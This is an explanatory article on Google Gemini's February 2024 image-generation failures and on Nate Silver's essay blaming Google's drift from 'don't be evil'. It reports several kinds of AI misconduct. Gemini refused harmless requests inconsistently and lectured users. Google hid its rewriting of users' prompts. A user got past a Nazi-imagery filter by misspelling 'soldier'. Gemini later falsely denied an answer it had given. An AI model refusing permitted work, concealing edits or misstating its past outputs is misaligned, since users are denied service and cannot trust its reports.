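# Nate Silver's essay on Google's Gemini and "don't be evil"

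## What did Gemini do in February 2024, and how did Google explain it?

Gemini is Google's chatbot and the family of AI models that runs it. In February 2024 Google added image generation to the chatbot, and within three weeks users were sharing its images of Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms. Google stopped the chatbot from generating images of people and apologised. Over the next two weeks, three of the company's leaders gave their accounts of what had gone wrong.

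Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, wrote an essay about the episode late that month in his newsletter, Silver Bulletin. He blamed the company's politics and its drift from an old motto, "don't be evil", whereas Google blamed faulty tuning. Forecasting gave him no special authority on chatbots, but he was hard to group with the right-wing accounts that had led the attack. He forecasts elections, and election odds can infuriate readers of any persuasion, as Brown remarked in *The Risk Guru Rides Again*. Silver had also tried Gemini himself and published the results, which the New York Times opinion column *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.* (2024) cited.

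### The images, the refusals and the suspension

Google added image generation to its chatbot, then called Bard, on 1 February 2024. The feature was free in most countries and used Imagen 2, Google's text-to-image model, according to Android Authority's *Google Bard's latest update turns your words into AI images* (2024). Hsiao (2024) announced the chatbot's new name on 8 February in *Bard becomes Gemini*.

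Complaints about Gemini's images of people grew in the week of 19 February. A former Google employee posted on X that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge white people, and attached results for requests such as "a Swedish woman" that showed mostly or only people of colour. Other users asked for historical figures. One requested a "1943 German Solidier", misspelling "soldier" on purpose to get past a filter on Nazi imagery. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people* described his screenshots, which appear to show Black, Asian and Indigenous soldiers in Nazi uniform. The account @EndofWokeness asked for a Founding Father and posted images of four men in colonial dress, none of them white, one in a Native American headdress. Its request for a pope produced images of an Indian woman and a Black man. Elon Musk amplified the posts, and by Thursday the New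 York Post had one of the pictures on its front page.

Reporters' own tests are stronger evidence than screenshots from hostile accounts. Robertson reported mixed results in *Google apologizes for 'missing the mark' after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*. A colleague's request for "a German soldier from 1943" produced what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. A request for a US senator from the 1800s produced pictures that Gemini labelled "diverse", including apparent Black and Native American women, although no woman served in the Senate until 1922. But "the Founding Fathers" returned group shots of almost exclusively white men. A Washington Post reporter also got white people when requesting an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and several other ordinary subjects. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) called it unclear how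 widespread the problem was, and nobody outside Google has had the logs needed to find out.

Some of the pictures are also more wrong than others. The Catholic Church bars women from the papacy, so a female pope is an error. No Black pope has been elected in modern times, but The Washington Post pointed out that several African cardinals were contenders at the time. Archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain. The pictures of senators are worse than those of popes or Vikings, and people who aren't on the political right could object to them too. As Robertson explained, a picture of a Black woman in the nineteenth-century Senate hides the discrimination that kept Black women out.

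Users also complained that Gemini refused some requests. According to Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures*, one user asked for scientists of various races and got images of a Black woman and a Hispanic woman, but requests for a "White", a "Caucasian" and a "European" scientist all failed. Other users reported that Gemini answered a request for a Norman Rockwell image with a lecture on "harmful stereotypes", and that it would show Lenin but not Hitler.

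In its first statement, on Wednesday 21 February, Google said that Gemini's wide range of people was "generally a good thing" for a product with users around the world, "but it's missing the mark here". Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, promised to keep varying the people in open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog, and to tune the system further for historical ones. The next morning, Thursday 22 February, Google announced on X that it was pausing all images of people, as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*.

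Users then turned to Gemini's written answers. In the best-known exchange, a user asked who had done society more harm, Musk by tweeting memes or Hitler. Gemini replied that "there is no right or wrong answer", according to Jewish Business News' *Nate Silver Slams Google's Gemini* (2024). Silver reported on 25 February that he had reproduced the answer, and said that Google should shut Gemini down. Stratechery, the technology analyst Ben Thompson's newsletter, reported that Gemini would not help to promote meat or write a brief about fossil fuels. In a 28 February letter to Google, the Montana Department of Justice (2024) objected to Gemini's answer that the laboratory-leak theory of COVID-19 "lacks substantial evidence", and to its refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre.

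These are single answers, and a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so they cannot show how often Gemini leaned one way. Still, it is hard to see how anything Google did to diversify pictures would lead Gemini to give an even-handed verdict on Hitler and Elon Musk posting memes.

### How a request becomes a picture

Google was trying to fix a real defect in image models. These models learn which pictures tend to go with which words from huge collections of captioned pictures, drawn largely from American and European web pages. If a request doesn't specify a person's race or sex, the model defaults to the most common association, which is often a caricature. When The Washington Post asked a rival model, Stable Diffusion XL, for images of a person receiving social services, it produced only non-white and mostly darker-skinned people. In the United States, 63 per cent of food-stamp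 recipients were white and 27 per cent were Black. The newspaper's requests for "a productive person" produced only images of white people, nearly all of them men.

There is also a commercial reason to intervene. A chatbot usually has no information about who is asking or whom they expect to see. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* explained that if it shows several pictures of different people, one of them is more likely to suit the user.

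A company can influence the pictures an image generator makes at several stages. It can first filter its training data or buy better data, as Adobe did when it paid photographers for thousands of new pictures for its Firefly generator. It can then tune the model, which means training it further after the initial round, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Both methods change the model itself and are expensive.

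The cheaper methods do not change the finished model. A developer can write hidden instructions that the language model receives with every user's message. The developer can use them to make the language model rewrite each prompt, so that the image model receives a longer, altered description instead of what the user typed. The image model starts from random noise and refines it in steps until the result fits that description. Refusal rules can stop a request before it reaches the image model, or block a picture before the user sees it. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, described another method to The Washington Post, in which the system makes ten pictures, ranks them by skin tone, and shows the user only the top four.

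A request for "a German soldier in 1943" mentions neither race nor sex, so a rule that looks only for missing details will apply to it, just as it would to "a person walking a dog". OpenAI introduced a rule of roughly this kind for its image generator, DALL-E, in July 2022. Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, used an instruction, allegedly leaked from DALL-E, that told the language model to "diversify depictions of ALL images with people" by stating a descent and a gender for each person. Under such an instruction, the request might become three: a white German soldier in 1943, a Black German soldier in 1943, and an Asian woman as a German soldier in 1943. The image model receives only the rewritten text, which doesn't separate the company's words from the user's, so it draws a Black man in a Wehrmacht uniform just as it would if the user had asked for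 one.

A blind rule like this will almost inevitably produce absurd results. Suppose the software picks one of two sexes and one of four broad ancestries at random, much like the crudest method that Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) tested in *Beyond Overcorrection*. It would then produce a white man one time in eight. Four white men in a row, which would be roughly accurate historically for the German army, would come up once in 4,096 attempts.

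The fault lies in rewriting requests without considering their context, since rewriting itself can work well. Friedrich and colleagues also tested a method in which a language model first completed a sentence about the likely sex and descent of, say, a pope. It did this several times, and the majority answer determined which attributes the software could vary. In their tests, this added variety without over-correction, meaning variety where the request or the facts rule it out.

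The claim that Google used prompt rewriting in February 2024 is an inference. Google confirmed only that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people. Mitchell offered rewriting as one of two possible mechanisms, and The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that Google "appears" to do something similar to OpenAI. Platformer stated it as fact but cited no source inside Google. Users also got Gemini to list words that it had supposedly added to a request for a leprechaun, such as "diverse" and "South Asian", and The Daily Wire's *Just When You Think The Google Gemini AI Story Can't Get Any Worse* treated the list as confirmation. The list is weak evidence because a language model can give a plausible but false description of how it works.

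The better evidence comes from Shaw and colleagues, who built an interface around the alleged DALL-E instruction. They found, anecdotally, that historical requests produced pictures much like those reported from Gemini. So rewriting prompts is enough to produce what users saw, and it is probably what happened, but tuning or a mixture of the two could have produced the same pictures.

### What Google's leaders said

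The fullest official account is *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, by Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president. Raghavan wrote that users who ask for football players probably want to see a range of people, and that Google had wanted Gemini to provide one. But a user who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, was supposed to get what the prompt described. He gave two causes for the failure. The tuning meant to produce a range "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

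Google announced the pause on 22 February. In his post the next day, Raghavan named Imagen 2 as the model that made the pictures. Friedrich and colleagues later misattributed the pictures to Imagen 3 and misdated the suspension to 23 February.

Raghavan's first cause explains the soldiers and the senators well. His second is less satisfying, because general over-caution about race should have blocked the Black scientist as well as the white one, and users reported that it blocked only the white one. He wrote that Google "did not want Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group", which rules out a policy but does not explain the pattern. He also did not say what had made the model more cautious over time, in a feature that was three weeks old. He discussed only images, although the argument had already begun to move to text.

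Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, addressed both the text and the image responses in a memo to staff on the evening of Tuesday 27 February. Albergotti (2024) published the memo in full in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*, and Google confirmed that it was genuine. Pichai called the responses "problematic" and said that some had "shown bias", a word that Raghavan had avoided. He gave no explanation beyond "we got it wrong", but he promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process, and more red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail before the public does.

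Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, spoke most frankly when he took questions at a hackathon a few days later. "We definitely messed up on the image generation," he said, blaming mostly a lack of thorough testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement' to work on AI*). He also went further than either colleague on text, saying that Google had not fully understood why the model "leans left in many cases" and had not intended it to (transcript in Ben's Bites, *Google's Co-founder answers questions about Gemini and AGI*). He added that any text model, including ChatGPT and Musk's Grok, would say things that feel far left if people tested it hard enough.

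Raghavan described a fault that Google had identified and could fix, but Brin described a lean that Google could not explain. Both accounts can be true, since Raghavan was talking about images and Brin mainly about text, but that leaves the text answers without an official explanation. Brin also said that Gemini should already be at least 80 per cent better on "the test cases that we've covered", which is a modest claim because February's embarrassments had come from cases that Google had not covered.

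Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, said that Gemini would be able to generate pictures of people again within about two weeks. The feature did not return until late August 2024, six months after Google suspended it, and it ran on a new image model, Imagen 3.

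## What does Silver argue, and where does "don't be evil" come in?

Silver argues that Google built political values into Gemini and hid from users what it was doing to their requests. He says both happened because Google gave up the standard it once summed up as "don't be evil". In his posts on X in the days before the essay, he was less sure what had gone wrong.

### The posts before the essay

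Silver likened Gemini's politics to those of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors, the elected council of one of the most left-wing cities in the United States. Ross Douthat repeated the remark in his New York Times column on 24 February. The joke implies a testable claim, that Gemini's answers are well to the left of the American public and probably to the left of most Democrats.

The next day, after getting the answer about Hitler and Musk's memes himself, Silver called Gemini "several months away from being ready for prime time" and found it astounding that Google had released it. Stratechery reprinted the post. This is a criticism of unfinished software, and the usual remedy is more testing. In another post, he wrote that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed". More testing won't help much with that if the company is content with the instructions. The essay mostly develops this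 second criticism.

### The argument in steps

A newspaper digest of commentary, which filed Silver under "Centrist", quoted the essay's harshest lines. Silver called Gemini "among the more disastrous product rollouts in the history of Silicon Valley" and said its results were "heavily inflected with politics", which made it "biased" and "inaccurate". He described Google's explanations as "pretty close to gaslighting" and said that changing users' requests without telling them "could reasonably be described as promoting disinformation".

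It takes some work to get from these charges to a corporate motto. One reconstruction goes like this:

1. Gemini's answers are politically slanted, and some of them are false.
2. They are like this because of how Google instructed Gemini, which included changing users' requests in secret.
3. A company that offers the public a source of information owes it accuracy, honesty and even-handedness, meaning that it treats comparable requests from opposing political sides alike.
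4. Google once accepted this duty and expressed it as "don't be evil".
5. Google no longer holds itself to the duty.
6. If it still did, it would not have released Gemini in this state.
7. So Gemini is the result of Google's abandoning "don't be evil".

Steps 3 and 6 are additions, and the conclusion doesn't follow without them. Most people would accept some version of step 3, at least until they had to say which requests are comparable. Step 6 is easier to dispute because it is a claim about what would have happened at Google under different principles, and a company with excellent principles can still rush out a bad product.

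Silver's practical demands don't depend on step 6 or on the motto "don't be evil". If the first three steps hold, Google had a duty and broke it, and that is reason enough to ask it to withdraw the product.

### Bias

Bias, inaccuracy and concealment are separate faults. A picture of a woman in the US Senate of 1850 is inaccurate, whether or not it is politically slanted. A chatbot that will write the case against having children but not the case for it is biased, even if every sentence it writes is true. If a company's software adds "South Asian" to a request for a picture of a person walking a dog and doesn't tell the user, the company has concealed the edit, even though the picture is neither false nor slanted.

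The Hitler answer is the best-known evidence for the charge of bias, but it is weak because Gemini was just as noncommittal on other questions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected dozens of Gemini's written answers that week in *The Gemini Incident Continues* (2024). In one, Ajit Pai, a Republican former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, asked Gemini to compare him with Hitler and got a similarly noncommittal answer. Gemini answered the same way about every other chair of the commission, a post that both parties have held. When Mowshowitz asked whether it is right or wrong to tell the truth, Gemini called that a complex question too.

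Gemini's inability to take a position on honesty is a bad defect but not a political one, because it doesn't shield the left from anything. It is more likely that Google had trained Gemini to avoid verdicts on contested matters, and that Gemini also avoided them on matters nobody contests.

Paired requests make a better test, and Mowshowitz thought they showed the central problem, which was that Gemini would argue for one position but not the opposite one. It would argue that rights come from a social contract, but not that God endowed people with them. It would help persuade someone not to have children, but a user reported that it refused to argue for having them. Mowshowitz tried the refused request himself after the complaint had spread, and got a half-hearted essay with a warning about environmental impact. Gemini also wrote a birthday toast for Musk but refused to write one for Tucker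 Carlson, the conservative broadcaster.

Other pairs are harder to read as political. Gemini would argue that Hank Williams was a better musician than Hank Williams Jr., but not the reverse. It refused to give advice on mining Bitcoin but gave advice on staking Ethereum, another way to earn cryptocurrency that uses far less electricity. It also refused to write a toast for Jeff Bezos, then wrote one on the Tuesday.

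Gemini refused some requests only some of the time, for no clear reason, and random refusals can look like political bias. Suppose Gemini had no politics and refused every request at random half the time. If a user submitted a left-wing request and its right-wing mirror, Gemini would answer only the left-wing one a quarter of the time. People who posted only those pairs would soon have many apparent examples of left-wing bias. To rule out chance, a tester would have to submit many pairs, many times each, and count the refusals on both sides.

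Silver was probably right about which way Gemini leaned, although the Hitler answer doesn't show it. Chance would have produced just as many embarrassing answers in the other direction, and plenty of people would have enjoyed posting them. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could get Gemini to refuse most of the reversed requests in a natural way. Brin's later admission that the model "leans left in many cases" is stronger evidence, since he had every reason not to make it.

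### Inaccuracy and concealment

The charge of inaccuracy is the easiest to establish. The pictures of nineteenth-century senators show it for images. For text, Mowshowitz cites Gemini's answer about effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Gemini associated the movement with white supremacism and violence, and Mowshowitz called the answer obvious nonsense even though he opposes the movement. Such errors don't establish a political cause, because every chatbot of the time also made plenty of nonpolitical errors.

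Silver's remaining charge against the product is that Google was "deliberately altering the user's language" to get results at odds with the request, "without informing users of this". Google probably did alter the language, though this is an inference that it never confirmed. If it did, the change was certainly deliberate, since software doesn't add ethnicities to a sentence by accident. But Silver's wording also suggests that Google wanted results that went against the request. Raghavan's account, in which Google wanted variety only where the user had left the matter open, is at least as plausible.

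"Disinformation" normally means falsehoods spread to deceive. The word is too strong for the pictures, because nobody at Google was trying to convince the public that the Wehrmacht recruited Asian women, and few users can have believed it. It comes closer to fitting the process, because users naturally assume that the picture they get is the model's response to the request they typed. Google knew that this was false when requests were rewritten, and it didn't tell users.

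According to an analysis relayed in *The Gemini Incident Continues*, Gemini's alleged instructions show that the added words reached the language model as though the user had written them. If so, the model also had a false record of the conversation. Mowshowitz worried that training a system around such mismatches would teach it to deceive, although all this depends on the instructions being genuine.

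Google could easily have disclosed the change by printing the revised request under the image. OpenAI already returned the rewritten prompt with each picture to developers who used its DALL-E 3 model. A Gemini user who saw "a Black German soldier in 1943" under the image would have known what had happened, but the picture would still have been wrong. A company can be entirely open about a bad rule, which is a good reason to keep the charge about disclosure separate from the others.

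### "Pretty close to gaslighting"

Google didn't quite gaslight people, in the sense of making them doubt what they had plainly seen. It agreed within a day or two that the pictures were wrong, and Raghavan's post was an apology. Silver's objection makes more sense alongside his remark that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed". Google presented the episode as a malfunction, but he thought the product was working as its makers had set it up.

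Both descriptions can be true, since software can follow an instruction and produce a result that nobody intended. The two sides disagree over how much the people who wrote the rule knew, or should have known, about its effects.

On that question, Mowshowitz supports Silver's case better than the Hitler answer does. He found Google's explanation highly disingenuous because Google never explained how it could have failed to notice the problem. Anyone who adds a request for diversity to every prompt should be able to guess how that will affect prompts about history. He also had little patience with Google's point that its users live all over the world, because Gemini had his location and didn't use it. But he didn't conclude that Google had planned the result. He assumed that the company hadn't fully realised what the system would produce and hadn't realised how bad it would look.

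The word "gaslighting" fits well only when applied to Gemini itself. When Mowshowitz asked the Musk question again after Google had patched it, Gemini called the comparison deeply offensive and denied that it would ever have answered otherwise. When he pasted in the answer Silver had received, Gemini reversed itself and promised an investigation, though there was no one to carry it out. A chatbot has no access to other people's conversations, so the denial was only plausible text, but a user who had seen the original answer could understandably find it sinister.

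### What Google promised in 2004

Google's employees used "don't be evil" internally before the public knew of it. By most accounts, Paul Buchheit, an early employee, suggested it at a meeting on company values in 2000 or 2001, though another account credits the engineer Amit Patel in 1999. It became a public commitment in 2004, when Google first sold shares. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, used it as a heading in their letter to investors, which was part of the share prospectus. They wrote under it that users trusted Google with important decisions, including medical and financial ones, and that its search results were "unbiased and objective".

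This passage is the best support for step 4, because the founders themselves tied the motto to unbiased information. But the rest of it is about money. Page and Brin went on to say that Google accepted no payment for its results and labelled its advertisements clearly, and they compared it to a well-run newspaper whose advertisers do not influence the articles. They used "unbiased" mainly to mean that nobody could buy a better place in the results. It is reasonable to extend the promise from advertisers to politics, and from a list of other people's web pages to answers that Google's own model writes, but both go beyond what the founders wrote.

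Google's code of conduct for employees had a broader version of the motto. Google opened the preface with it and explained that it was partly about giving users "unbiased access to information". In 2015 Google became a subsidiary of a new holding company, Alphabet, whose code used the phrase "Do the right thing", but Google's own code kept the old motto. In 2018 Google rewrote the preface without the motto or the explanation. It left "don't be evil" in the last sentence of the code, beside a request that employees speak up if they see something that isn't right.

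Google demoted the motto in the text of its code but did not delete it, although many writers have wrongly reported a deletion. EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter, says that Google removed the motto from the code in 2018, and Nusca (2025), in *Google's AI views evolve in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape*, calls it "dead and buried".

The motto's demotion gives Silver's argument some support. In 2018 Google removed the sentence he would most want to keep, which told employees how the motto applied to information. But that was almost six years before Gemini's pictures, and a new preface is weak evidence of a new attitude, since few engineers are likely to have consulted the old one when deciding how to rank web pages.

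Silver presumably means that Google abandoned the motto in practice. That would be a serious charge, and it needs evidence other than Gemini's failure, in what Google's staff decided or stopped checking beforehand. If the only sign that Google had dropped its standard is that Gemini fell short of it, then saying that Google abandoned its principles adds little to saying that Gemini was bad, and doesn't explain why it was.

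### The AI Principles

By then Google had a newer and more detailed standard, the AI Principles, which it published in June 2018 after employees protested against its work on a US military drone programme. Donig's *A Vanishing Act* places the principles in the years of the "techlash", when technology companies answered public anger with prominent commitments to the public good. It also connects them with Google's beginnings under "don't be evil".

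The document listed seven objectives for AI and four kinds of application that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that breaks international norms. The second objective was to "avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias". An employee could have cited it to defend diversifying pictures, since an image model that shows only white people as productive does reinforce a bias. But Google listed political belief as well as race and gender under this objective, so a conservative who couldn't get Gemini to write a birthday toast could have cited it too.

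This complicates step 5. When Google released Gemini, it still had a written rule against unfair treatment over politics, and the same document promised to make accurate information available. Google broke those commitments, or at least failed to check whether it was keeping them, but it hadn't given them up. A company that ignores a principle it still holds needs someone with the authority to stop a launch, rather than a fresh commitment to the principle.

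A year later, in February 2025, Google dropped the AI Principles' list of applications it would not pursue, including its pledge on weapons and surveillance. It disclosed the change in a brief note at the top of the principles page, according to EnterpriseAM. Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior executive, defended the new version by pointing to global competition over AI. The new version kept a shorter commitment to avoid unfair bias.

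Silver wrote his essay a year before this revision, so he could not have used it as evidence. The revision does show a company abandoning a principle, with a pledge on the page one week and gone the next. Its consequences were also more concrete. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes trying to stop Google from making a deal with the military that he considered unethical. He asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to use his influence against it. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support killer robots, and the former employee doubts that Dean did as asked.

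Silver quoted "don't be evil" to criticize a chatbot's left-leaning answers, and critics of the 2025 revision quoted it to criticize military contracts. Because the motto fits both complaints equally well, it is little help in deciding what Google owed its users in either case.

### What Silver wanted done

Silver was more definite about what Google should do than about what had gone wrong. He said Google should "pull the plug on Gemini", give the public a "thorough accounting" of the failure, and "hire, terminate or reposition staff" to prevent it from happening again. If Google refused, he said, it should face "immediate regulatory and shareholder scrutiny".

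Google never withdrew Gemini, and the closest it came to a public accounting was Raghavan's post on the images. In the following days, it cut fewer than ten of about 250 people from a trust and safety team and told others to work "around the clock" on Gemini. Google said the cuts were part of a reorganisation it had planned long before. Ben Thompson of Stratechery had gone further than Silver, suggesting that Google consider changes "up to and including CEO Sundar Pichai".

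Politicians quickly took up the regulatory part. Montana sent its letter, and Republicans in Congress opened an inquiry into whether the Biden administration had influenced Google's decisions. Mowshowitz saw no need for that theory. Regulators would have had their strongest case on concealment, since American consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers. No federal law in 2024 required a chatbot to be politically even-handed or to say that Hitler did more harm than a meme.

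Alphabet's shares were down only about 1.5 per cent over five trading days when *The Gemini Incident Continues* appeared. By 4 March they had fallen 7.6 per cent in a month, while a fund tracking the Nasdaq's largest companies hardly moved.

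## Was the cause abandoned principles, or something else?

Silver's essay seems to have attracted much less comment than his posts on X. A newspaper digest quoted its harshest lines on 1 March 2024, under the headline "Heads Should Roll Over Gemini". The digest left out "don't be evil" and added no argument of its own.

Much of the other coverage of Silver around that time, by Jewish Business News, Ross Douthat and Ben Thompson among others, was about the posts. The writers below were explaining the same failure, mostly within the same fortnight, but they weren't responding to the essay. Most of them blamed something other than Google forgetting its "don't be evil" motto.

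### A culture of telling users what to believe

Silver argued that Google had stopped living up to "don't be evil", whereas Thompson thought some of its employees may have taken the motto too far. In Stratechery, in the week of 26 February, Thompson wrote that Google had largely kept the promise its founders attached to the motto, since it still didn't sell places in its search results. But he suspected that some employees had come to find the motto too modest and thought Google had to be "anti-evil", and that years of monopoly had let them mistake this for a right to tell users what to believe.

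Thompson compared Google to Microsoft, whose employees paraded hearses for the iPhone and the BlackBerry when they finished Windows Phone 7. Microsoft had been dominant for so long that nobody there questioned whether it would achieve its ambitions. The comparison helps explain how a company full of clever people can miss something obvious, but Thompson's evidence about Google itself is weaker. He cited a leaked video of a staff meeting after the 2016 election, in which executives expressed dismay at the result, and he offered the link to Gemini as a guess.

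Several former employees later supported him. Block and Reingold (2024), in *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, published on 19 March, quoted people who blamed the company's commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). They said engineers had to list the "DEI impact" of even the tiniest software fixes. But the most prominent of them, Shaun Maguire, left Google's venture-capital arm, which called his account of its hiring baseless, in 2019. Many of the complaints are about hiring and promotion, and bad hiring would not necessarily stop a company from testing its image generator.

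If the politics of Google's staff caused the failure, Gemini's slant should have appeared in both text and pictures, and it did. Companies with a different culture should also have avoided the problem, but the evidence supports this prediction less well. In *Google's AI problems expose deeper industry dilemma*, published on 1 March, Albergotti (2024) reported his tests of OpenAI's DALL-E. It refused to draw a beautiful white model, and when he asked for a beautiful Black model, it drew women who weren't Black. A request for "white cultural heritage activities" returned two black boxes, but a request for Black people taking part in Black culture returned people drumming and dancing in traditional African clothes.

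OpenAI had no search monopoly to protect it and no twenty-five-year-old culture that could decay. Its staff may well vote as Google's do, so the comparison doesn't rule out Silicon Valley's politics as a cause. But it is evidence against any cause specific to Google, including the abandonment of "don't be evil."

### Fear and haste

In late February, Forrest Brazeal, who had left Google the month before, described his former colleagues in his newsletter Good Tech Things as smart people with no malicious agenda who lived "in deathly fear of screwing up a good thing". He explained Google's odd decisions by asking whom the company feared that day. By his account, it rushed out products when people said it was falling behind on AI, adjusted the model when they warned about biased models, and took the feature offline when they laughed at the adjusted model.

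Thompson at first accused Google of timidity too, but he changed his mind once users turned to the text answers, because he thought a company that openly expresses such opinions is hardly timid. Timidity could still explain those answers. If a company fears one set of critics much more than another, its chatbot will mostly offend the second set, and the result will look like conviction. Google had good reason to fear accusations of racism in particular, since its photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015.

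One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter went further and argued that Google had made a sensible choice, because somebody was going to complain about Gemini whatever it did, and complaints about "wokeness" were the least likely to lead to regulation. Montana's letter and the congressional inquiry suggest this would have been a poor bet.

Fear explains well why Gemini avoided taking a position on almost everything, including whether to tell the truth. Brazeal also thought Google's quick apology was evidence against an "evil cabal" of leftists, but this evidence is weak because a company caught pushing an agenda would probably have apologised just as fast.

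Matthew Yglesias, a political commentator, put more weight on haste. According to Mowshowitz, he thought Google had been in something of a panic to release AI products before they were ready. An anonymous former employee later gave a similar account in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*. The source said that expert reviewers had judged the chatbot unsafe to release, but the head of their team edited their responses and passed the product up to the leadership. She defended the decision by saying it was a preview. According to the source, staff who wanted to examine the training data were told there was no time, "because we are losing to ChatGPT".

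Google replied that these were old claims from a single former employee and misrepresented how it launched products. The claims do seem to concern mainly the chatbot's original release as Bard, a year before the pictures. But Wired also described a rush in March 2025, in a long history of Google's "two-year frenzy" to catch up with OpenAI. According to Android Authority's summary, *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025), early prototypes of Bard gave "comically bad" racial stereotypes, and prototypes of the image generator had the same problem. A team with little time to correct this could easily have chosen the crudest fix.

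Haste can explain why a company makes mistakes, but not why they lean in a particular political direction. It should also cause failures that have nothing to do with politics. Google had one within months, when it put an unpolished AI on its search page that gave out what The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called "shoddy information".

### One rule for every picture

The former employees contradict one another. Those who spoke to Block and Reingold said Google was preoccupied with diversity, while the Fox Business source said its leaders had stopped caring about fairness.

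Margaret Mitchell's explanation allows for both possibilities. Writing in Time in February 2024, she argued that Google had followed only part of her field's advice. Its developers foresaw that the model would show too many white people in neutral or flattering pictures and corrected for it, but they did not work through the different things people would ask for, such as historical scenes.

Mitchell guessed that the people best at foreseeing such uses had too little power. She isn't neutral, since Google fired her, but the Fox Business source described a similar arrangement, in which reviewers could ask a product team to run tests and the team could refuse. So Google could have spent heavily on diversity while ignoring the staff most likely to spot this mistake.

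If Mitchell is right, the errors should occur mostly in requests where context matters, especially historical ones. The images of soldiers and senators fit that explanation, but the text answers fit it less well, because a failure to separate historical requests from modern ones wouldn't make Gemini argue against having children and refuse to argue for it.

Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, assumed in a popular thread that Google had never meant to produce such pictures. He argued that this made the problem much bigger than it looked, because a leading AI company had failed to get its own system to do what it wanted. Mowshowitz discussed the thread at length.

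Albergotti's tests give this some support. OpenAI had instructed DALL-E not to make everyone in an occupation the same sex or race. DALL-E added a woman to pictures of Wall Street bankers, but its Wall Street stock traders were all white men, as were the five orthopaedic surgeons it drew. Similar rules seem to have produced too little variety at OpenAI and too much at Google. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* describes such fixes as "extremely brittle".

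Still, Google could probably have controlled the pictures much better than it did. Mowshowitz suspected that he and one engineer could build a decent system for this in a day. It would first ask a language model who was likely to appear in the scene, like the method that Friedrich and colleagues later tested. He thought it could easily reach about 99 per cent accuracy, which is far too low for blocking dangerous material but good enough for depicting Vikings. The text answers are better evidence for Wong's view than the pictures are, since Brin couldn't explain why the answers leaned as they did.

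### What did Google's staff know?

On 23 February, before publishing the essay, Silver wrote on X that asking for Vikings or hockey players was "the base case, not an edge case". He asked how a $1.8 trillion company had approved something so predictable. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Brin's explanation was mostly that Google hadn't tested thoroughly.

Some Google employees gave a different answer. Mike Solana, who runs Pirate Wires, a publication openly contemptuous of corporate diversity programmes, published interviews with Google staff in early March in *Google's Culture of Fear*. According to Solana, people close to the project said that someone had warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before the launch, and that the team knew its diversity rules were making even harmless results worse.

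Solana's sources described the machinery as well:

1. The chatbot recognised a request for a picture and passed it to a smaller language model that existed only to rewrite prompts. Google had trained this model on examples that a third model produced from a pages-long statement on diversity.
2. The smaller model turned "show me an auto mechanic" into several requests, such as an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls and an African American woman holding a wrench.
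3. The image model checked these requests against ordinary safety rules, drew the pictures and checked them again.

One person told Solana that the team spent "probably half of our engineering hours" on this. The account is the most direct evidence that Google rewrote prompts, which Albergotti noted Bloomberg had also reported. Solana's sources are anonymous, and employees who disliked Google's politics had the most reason to contact him. But resentment is a less likely explanation for a description this specific than for a general complaint about the culture.

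If someone did warn the team, poor testing can't be the whole explanation, because the fault had already been found. But a warning would show only that some staff expected the variety to appear in the wrong places, not that anyone wanted these particular pictures. A manager who heard the warning and launched on schedule would have been negligent, or would have decided that a few absurd pictures were acceptable.

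Other details in Solana's article suggest that Google didn't plan the pictures. Nobody he spoke to could name a person responsible, and offers of help from other teams got lost or ignored. His sources also said that the Gemini team was most embarrassed by the pictures of Black and Asian Nazis, because they offended people of colour. Solana took this as proof that the team had learned the wrong lesson. The embarrassment is also good evidence that the team hadn't intended the pictures, since it had presumably written the diversity rules with people of colour in mind.

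Mowshowitz thought outsiders couldn't tell how much was intent and how much was error, and that no mixture "would be especially comforting". Dated records from the launch review could help separate the two, since they might show what the warning said and whether anyone with the authority to delay the launch had read it.

The best support for Silver's claim about the motto comes from the Fox Business source, who said that Google's reviewers used to assess how a model might affect users but later assessed what risk it posed to the business. But the source blamed competition with ChatGPT and complained that Google cared too little about bias, whereas Silver objected to Google's politics. If the source is right, Google did drop a principle, but for a commercial reason that would have applied whatever its staff believed.

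### Did the public stop trusting Google?

Solana called the episode a breach of public trust and wrote that terrified investors had wiped more than $70 billion off Google's value. That was about 4 per cent of the company's value, then $1.7 trillion. Mowshowitz cited a smaller fall, 1.5 per cent over five trading days, and concluded that investors didn't think the incident mattered much.

Investors had other reasons to sell. Solana himself argued that Gemini was much worse than its main competitors and that AI threatened Google's search business. Either problem would worry a shareholder who didn't care about Gemini's politics.

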